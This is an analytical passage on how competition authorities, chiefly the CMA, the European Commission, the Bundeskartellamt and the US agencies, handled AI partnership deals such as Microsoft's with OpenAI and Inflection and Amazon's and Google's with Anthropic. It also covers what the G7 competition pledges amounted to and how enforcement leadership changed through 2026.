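Microsoft's deal with Inflection was the clearest test of licence-and-hire arrangements. Microsoft argued that it had only recruited people, who each chose to accept a job, and that it took a non-exclusive licence so that they could work without fear of a lawsuit. Inflection still owned its chatbot, Pi. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) rejected this argument. Microsoft had taken on almost the whole team, including two co-founders, along with the team's shared know-how and access to Inflection's intellectual property. The team then continued at least its consumer work at Microsoft. The CMA concluded that a team with relevant know-how may count as an enterprise even without other assets.

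To reach the 25% threshold, the CMA counted ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's share of chatbot use, because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. It then cleared Microsoft's deal with Inflection, finding that it was not likely to harm competition. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had very few users, and competitors did not see its emotional intelligence as much of a threat. They could also copy the features that Inflection was developing. Because the finding depended on Inflection being weak, a similar deal for a successful developer could end differently.

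Germany's Bundeskartellamt also decided in November 2024 that the Inflection deal was a merger in substance, but could not review it because Inflection had no substantial operations in Germany. The European Commission had taken the same view that the deal was a merger. It dropped the case in September 2024, after the EU's highest court ruled that national authorities could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves, and the countries that had asked the Commission to act withdrew their requests.

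The CMA took much longer to review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. It began its inquiry in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and his staff during the dispute. The CMA suspected Microsoft had moved from material influence over OpenAI to *de facto* control.

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) found that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in Altman's return to OpenAI. Microsoft had heard of his dismissal less than an hour before the public did. But the CMA also found that Microsoft could use its supply of computing capacity to put pressure on OpenAI. In 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a software company that competed with one of Microsoft's products, and the collaboration did not go ahead.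 However, OpenAI had also found new investors, won more freedom to use other suppliers and launched a business version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's own customers. The CMA concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it.

By the time Microsoft acknowledged that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, the CMA could no longer review the original investment. The CMA had chosen not to review it when it was made because OpenAI then sold nothing in Britain. This is a weakness in applying merger law to partnerships, because a stake may look unimportant until the time limit for review has passed, and the developer may become a market leader years later without any new change of control.

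The CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. Competition Intelligence (2024) explains that Amazon's consultation rights could in principle have contributed to a finding of material influence, but the deal met neither size test. CCIA (2024), a technology industry group, had argued in its submission that a 25% share was implausible in a field where the CMA itself had identified over 300 competitors. The CMA ended its case on Google's investment in Anthropic because it did not believe that Google had material influence over the company (CMA, *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry*, 2024).

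| Deal | Authority and date | Outcome | Did it assess harm to competition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft/OpenAI | Bundeskartellamt, November 2023 | Outside its jurisdiction: OpenAI had no substantial German operations when Microsoft first invested | No |
| Microsoft/OpenAI | European Commission, June 2024 | Outside its jurisdiction: no lasting control | No |
| Microsoft/OpenAI | CMA, March 2025 | Outside its jurisdiction: no move to *de facto* control | No |
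| Microsoft/Inflection | CMA, September 2024 | A merger, cleared | Yes |
| Microsoft/Inflection | European Commission, September 2024 | Dropped after countries withdrew their requests | No |
| Microsoft/Inflection | Bundeskartellamt, November 2024 | Outside its jurisdiction: no substantial German operations | No |
| Amazon/Anthropic | CMA, September 2024 | Outside its jurisdiction: too small in the UK | No |
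| Alphabet/Anthropic | CMA, November 2024 | Outside its jurisdiction: no material influence | No |

Only one of these eight outcomes involved a judgment about competition. The CMA decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI or Amazon's with Anthropic, and in the OpenAI case it stated that this was not a finding of "no competition concerns". Press coverage often presented such decisions as approvals, as in TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* and Jersey Evening Post's *Competition regulator clears Amazon's partnership with AI firm Anthropic*.

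According to TechRadar, Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove told the BBC that the OpenAI outcome was a sign that the technology industry had persuaded the prime minister to "defang our competition regulator". The government was pressing regulators to support economic growth at the time. The CMA's published reasoning gives a less political explanation, and OpenAI did become less dependent on Microsoft during the inquiry. But the CMA redacted so much confidential evidence that outsiders can't easily check where it drew the line between strong influence and control.

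### How the deals have changed

Microsoft gave up part of its exclusivity as OpenAI's cloud provider in January 2025. It kept a right of first refusal on new computing capacity but let OpenAI pursue Stargate, a data-centre project with a planned initial investment of $100 billion, with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that Microsoft would also give up the right of first refusal. Microsoft received roughly 27% of OpenAI's restructured business, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In April 2026, the two companies made Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology non-exclusive and agreed that OpenAI could sell its products on any cloud.

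These changes reduce lock-in. A developer with several suppliers can bargain between them, and a cloud company that withholds capacity is more likely to lose the developer's business. Amazon told the Jersey Evening Post that investing in Anthropic helps "spur entry and competition", which is a fair point. Without money from Amazon and Google, Anthropic might not have become a serious competitor to OpenAI.

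The same few suppliers now own stakes in several competing developers. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. In February 2026, OpenAI announced investments of up to $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia all have a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they may gain less from a price war between the two developers than an investor in only one would.

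Nvidia's investments raise a separate concern because it sells chips to nearly everyone. A chip maker that finances its customers helps them buy more of its chips, and it may be tempted to put them first in a shortage or discourage them from trying a competitor's. Nvidia joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024. In December 2025 it made a licence-and-hire deal with Groq, a start-up whose chips for running AI models competed with its own. Groq stayed in business as a separate company, but its founder and other senior staff went to Nvidia. Of all these deals, this one probably comes closest to the July signatories' fear of a major firm co-opting a competitive threat.

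The looser contracts seem to have reduced the risk that one cloud company will control one developer, while the overlapping investments have increased the risk that the leading developers will compete less hard with one another and with their suppliers. Merger law is better suited to the first problem, because authorities usually examine one deal at a time and look for dependence on a single partner. If a developer has four large investors and three cloud providers, each of the four investments may fall outside the authorities' jurisdiction.

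## What the signatories committed to and what followed

Merger law does not always cover partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, and neither joint statement changed that. The signatories promised to use their existing powers, and they worded most of their promises so loosely that it is hard to say what would break one.

### What each pledge asks for

Neither text is a treaty, so one authority can't enforce it against another. A company harmed by an authority's inaction would have to rely on ordinary law. The table lists the main pledges, starting with the most definite.

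| Pledge | Text | Strength of the wording | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrutinise claims that interoperability requires sacrifices of privacy or security | Both | The authorities say they will do it | Accepting such a claim from a dominant firm without testing it |
| Address risks before they become entrenched or irreversible | July | "Committed", but only with "available powers" | Having the evidence and the power to act, and waiting until competitors had left the market |
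| Monitor AI markets | Both | A promise of vigilance in July, an aim in Rome | Having nobody who follows these markets |
| Build technical skills | Rome | A general aim | Losing specialists and not replacing them |
| Share an understanding of the issues | Both | "As appropriate" in July, an aim to cooperate more in Rome | Ending contact with the other authorities |
| Use existing powers | July | "Where appropriate" | Almost nothing, since each authority decides what is appropriate |
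| Consider forward-looking remedies | Rome | Only to "consider" them | Refusing to discuss them |

The pledge to act early is the most substantive, but a breach would be difficult to prove because an authority can usually say it lacked the evidence or the power to act, as the CMA could about Microsoft's original investment in OpenAI. Acting early on less evidence also means authorities will more often stop something harmless. The signatories did not say how much evidence they would require.

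An authority that never opened an AI case could still claim to have used its powers "where appropriate". The phrase is still reasonable, because an enforcer can't promise to bring cases before it has seen the evidence. A company under investigation could also cite such a promise as proof that the authority had already made up its mind.

It is easier to check whether the authorities have monitored the markets. *G7 Competition Authorities against AI risks* (2024), from the Italian host, AGCM, summarises the authorities' aims as understanding AI technologies and business models better, monitoring the markets continuously and cooperating more closely. France has made its monitoring public, with a study of generative AI in June 2024 and an opinion on AI agents two years later.

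The evidence on skills is less encouraging, at least in Washington. Law360's *'Experience Drain' Leaves FTC, DOJ Staffers More Hesitant* reported that a chief of the DOJ's Antitrust Division said, months before he left, that applicants no longer needed the substantial profile the division used to require. He presented this as good news for young lawyers. Inexperienced staff will probably find it harder to bring a novel case against a company with excellent lawyers, though his remark doesn't show that the agencies lost their AI specialists.

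A forward-looking remedy addresses where a market is heading as well as the harm an authority has already proved. Judge Mehta's restrictions on how Google distributes Gemini are an example. They came from a much older lawsuit and did not result from the promise made in Rome, which the signatories could fulfil with a single meeting.

### "Sovereign and independent"

The European Commission, CMA, DOJ and FTC kept their decisions "sovereign and independent", so a finding by one does not bind the others. Each applies its own law and defends its decisions in its own courts, and none could lawfully have promised to follow a foreign agency. Their decisions can differ widely, as they did when Microsoft wanted to buy the games company Activision Blizzard. The FTC sued to stop the deal, the CMA blocked it in April 2023 and the European Commission approved it with conditions the following month.

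The signatories promised to share "an understanding of the issues", which covers theories of harm and general knowledge of the industry. It doesn't cover confidential evidence, which an authority usually can't send abroad without the company's consent. In July 2024 the FTC and the CMA were both examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic, but the July statement gave the CMA no right to see what the FTC had collected.

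On the day of publication, the CMA added a note that signing did not change how it reviewed mergers in its AI partnership cases. The note listed Microsoft's deals with OpenAI and Inflection and Amazon's deal with Anthropic, all of which were still undecided. Cardell had just signed a text warning about such partnerships, so the companies might otherwise have argued that the CMA had prejudged their cases. None of the three outcomes suggests that the statement biased the CMA against the companies.

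### What the texts leave out

The signatories created no new powers and planned no joint investigations. They set no deadlines, committed no money and did not promise to report on their progress. Some of this was unavoidable, because only legislatures can give authorities new powers and agency heads can't set their own budgets. Governments took part in Rome and could have gone further, but they mentioned regulation and public computing capacity only as possibilities.

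Each authority could have agreed to publish a yearly list of its AI inquiries and their results. This would have taken little work, and outsiders could at least have judged what the authority's "vigilance" amounted to.

Neither text calls for separating cloud businesses from model development. Under such a rule, a company could rent computing capacity to AI developers or build its own models, but not both. That would remove the incentive to turn away competing developers, which is the source of the first risk in the July statement. But the rule would be drastic, because Google would have to split its cloud business from Gemini. A strict version might also force Amazon and Microsoft to sell their stakes in developers, which would then lose some of their largest investors.

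The four July signatories had unequal powers to make a company sell a business. The CMA can order a sale after a market investigation, without proving that the company broke the law. In the United States and the EU, an authority can generally force a sale only by proving a violation or objecting to a merger.

### Symbol or warning?

Sceptics can point out that the search case against Google, the CMA's OpenAI inquiry and the FTC's partnership study all began before the July statement, and that most of the statement's ideas were already in the G7's Tokyo text.

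Lawyers took the texts more seriously. The law firm Mayer Brown wrote in Mondaq's *US DOJ and FTC Join G7 Competition Authorities* that the Rome communiqué "strongly suggests" that the American agencies and their foreign counterparts intended to bring more enforcement actions against AI companies. Law firms pass such warnings to clients who are still negotiating contracts, which is probably the main way a non-binding statement could change behaviour.

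Suppose an exclusivity clause is worth $50 million to a cloud company, and an investigation would cost the company $400 million in fees, delay and concessions. The clause is profitable only if the chance of an investigation is below 12.5%. If a joint statement raises the company's estimate of that chance from 10% to 15%, the company drops the clause, even though no authority has opened a case.

A common analysis also makes it harder for a company to describe the same deal differently to each authority. Three authorities agreed that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger in substance, but they might well have agreed without a joint statement because the facts were unusually clear.

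Nobody has measured either effect. The best-documented change in behaviour, OpenAI's growing independence from Microsoft, began during a CMA inquiry and also suited OpenAI commercially. This suggests investigations matter more than statements, though a statement may make the threat of an investigation more credible.

### The summits after Rome

Canada hosted the next G7 competition summit in Ottawa on 1 and 2 October 2025. The main subject was algorithmic pricing, which had been a secondary concern in the July statement. The delegates discussed recent cases, ways of detecting misconduct and the effect on competition policy, with a new OECD note as background. The authorities also updated a compendium that describes each one's work on digital markets and the approaches they share, according to the Competition Bureau's *Canada hosts G7 Summit discussing competition issues related to algorithmic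 pricing* (2025). The compendium is the closest thing the G7 has to a progress report, but it does not assess whether the authorities kept the commitments they made in Rome.

The Bureau listed delegates from Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the EU, but none from the United States, and gave no reason for the absence. A plausible explanation is that the US federal government shut down for lack of funding on the day the summit began. The absence is therefore weak evidence about American policy, but it meant that the country where most of the leading AI companies are based was not represented at the summit.

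AI inputs returned to the international agenda that December, when the OECD's competition committee held a session on AI infrastructure. France's contribution, the OECD's *La Concurrence dans les infrastructures d'intelligence artificielle* (2025), drew on its own study from the previous year. According to the OECD's record, the discussion covered chips, computing capacity, data centres, cloud services, energy and networks. Participants thought that access to computing capacity had become an important source of advantage for companies further down the AI stack. They saw that arrangements linking the layers could stabilise supply and make research more rewarding, but worried that some companies might get essential inputs late or on worse terms, according to the OECD's summary.

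In their declaration of 29 May 2026, G7 digital and technology ministers welcomed a summit on competition in AI inputs and backed a shared vocabulary for different degrees of AI openness (G7, 2026). The vocabulary could help competition authorities, because a company may call a model "open" while restricting what competitors can do with it.

The summit took place in Paris on 4 December 2026. The Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition authority, hosted it with the economy ministry's directorate for competition, consumer affairs and fraud control, according to its notice *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its French-language notice, *La France accueille le Sommet des autorités de concurrence du G7* (2026), adds that government representatives took part. Neither notice lists the delegations or mentions an adopted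 text, so it is unclear whether the Americans attended or whether the G7 agreed on a successor to the Rome communiqué. The next meeting will depend largely on the United States, which takes over the G7 presidency in 2027.

### New leaders in Washington

By the end of January 2025, six months after the July statement, Vestager, Kanter and Khan had left office, and Cardell was the only one of the four signatories still in her post.

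Andrew Ferguson replaced Khan as chair of the FTC and was still leading it in June 2026, when MLex profiled him in *FTC chair leads with singular authority* (Vasant and Swift, 2026). In a March 2026 speech, he said that under a conservative approach to antitrust, the problem is concentrated market power, not "bigness" as such (Ferguson, 2026, *Prepared Remarks of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*). The July signatories could have agreed, since they too had focused on market power.

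The White House has been warier of enforcement. Its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, called for a review of FTC investigations begun under the previous administration to ensure that they did not rest on theories that unduly burdened AI innovation. But the plan also supported open models and better access to computing power for start-ups and academics. The administration shared part of the concern about key inputs, but preferred to increase supply rather than police suppliers.

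The DOJ has changed leaders more often. Gail Slater, who had spent ten years as an antitrust lawyer at the FTC, was confirmed as head of the Antitrust Division on 12 March 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Abigail Slater*. She announced her departure on 12 February 2026 amid tension over the approval of large mergers, according to the Associated Press' *Top Trump antitrust official leaves post following disputes over big mergers* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Antitrust Boss Quit as White House Sought Ouster* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the White House had asked her to resign. Omeed Assefi became acting head.

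By July 2026 Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward was directly overseeing the DOJ Antitrust Division. He had taken over without a formal announcement or any consultation with the Senate, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. President Trump chose Adam Candeub to lead the division permanently, and several Democrats challenged Candeub's independence at his confirmation hearing (Law360's *Senate Panel Presses DOJ Antitrust Pick On Independence*).

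Democrats had raised the same issue at an FTC hearing in April, where they criticised Trump's dismissal of the agency's Democratic commissioners (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). Woodward has defended political control, saying it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials (Law360, *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*). The French authority took almost the opposite view in its speech to the *2026 National Fair Competition Conference of China* (Autorité de la concurrence, 2026), calling independence from policymakers a prerequisite for credible enforcement. In the July statement, the signatories used "independent" mainly to mean independent of one another and did not mention independence from their own governments.

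Merger review has become quicker and friendlier to companies. The DOJ introduced a "targeted" version of the second request, the demand for documents it issues in an in-depth merger investigation. In Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option*, lawyers at Paul Weiss called this a departure from the previous administration's position.

The agencies have nevertheless kept looking at the AI stack. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) says the FTC is reportedly investigating whether Arm, which licenses processor designs to other chip companies, is exploiting its control of those designs while competing with its customers in data-centre chips. The DOJ is inquiring into Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish and download open models. Slater, a Trump appointee, has also warned since leaving that a dominant cloud provider might favour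 its own AI products through prices, bundling or better access to computing capacity. Her analysis is much the same as Khan's and Kanter's, which suggests that support for the theory has continued beyond the signatories' time in office.

### London and Brussels

In January 2025, the British government replaced the CMA's chair with an interim one, Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business. In a non-binding strategic steer that May, ministers asked the CMA to give more weight to growth and investment. They also asked it not to duplicate other authorities' work where action abroad would solve the problem in Britain. The second request fits the July statement's language about cross-border problems, but those problems could go unaddressed if every authority waits for another to act.

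Parliament had meanwhile given the CMA new powers over the largest digital companies, and these took effect in January 2025. That October the CMA used them to designate Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which lets it set rules for Google's conduct in advance. The designation covers the AI answers in Google's search results, but the CMA left out the Gemini assistant for now. British policy has therefore combined stronger legal tools with more political pressure for restraint.

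In Brussels, Teresa Ribera took over Vestager's competition portfolio in December 2024. In a letter setting out her tasks, the Commission president asked her to revise the merger guidelines to give proper weight to resilience, efficiency and innovation. At a conference in November 2026, the French authority's president said that merger control was "under pressure from all sides" to take account of aims such as economic sovereignty and the environment, and that authorities should avoid making trade-offs that only elected politicians can decide (Autorité de la concurrence, *10ème Journée franco-allemande de la concurrence*, 2026).

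Ten civil society organisations have asked European authorities to investigate Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, partly to protect Europe's "strategic autonomy". They fear that Nvidia could steer developers of open models towards its own chips and software. Nvidia has pledged to keep the platform open to other companies' chips and cloud services, and European regulators are examining the pledge. But EU merger review normally requires at least two of the companies to have more than €250 million each in EU turnover, and Bologa notes that Hugging Face's annual revenue is only $150 million.

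The Commission has previously reviewed a smaller Nvidia deal, the purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software manages AI computing. The deal fell below the EU threshold, but Italy referred it to the Commission. Nvidia challenged the Commission's right to review it, and an EU court is due to rule in December 2026. If Nvidia wins, the Commission will find it harder to examine takeovers of small but important AI companies, even if it wants to keep its promise to act early.

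### Cooperation between AI companies on safety

Neither joint statement considers that AI companies might want to cooperate to make their products safer. In September 2026 a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about such collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. Europe's antitrust chief said AI companies need to be regulated and argued that competition reduces AI risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

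The legal risk depends largely on what the companies agree to do. Sharing news of a security flaw or developing a common test need not restrict competition. An agreement to delay new models is much riskier, because it limits what competitors offer customers. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. It held that a group can't defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. EU law as written is somewhat more flexible, because it allows a restrictive agreement if the benefits reach consumers, the restrictions go no further than necessary and enough competition remains.

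AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they can coordinate a slowdown of development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from challengers. The suspicion is reasonable, since companies that agree on a pace of development also agree on how hard to compete. But a developer that slows down alone may lose customers to a less careful one, so the companies' argument for acting together can't be dismissed as self-interest.

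Only Congress could grant the broad exemption the companies want. The DOJ can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a specific plan, but its answer would not stop customers or competitors from suing.
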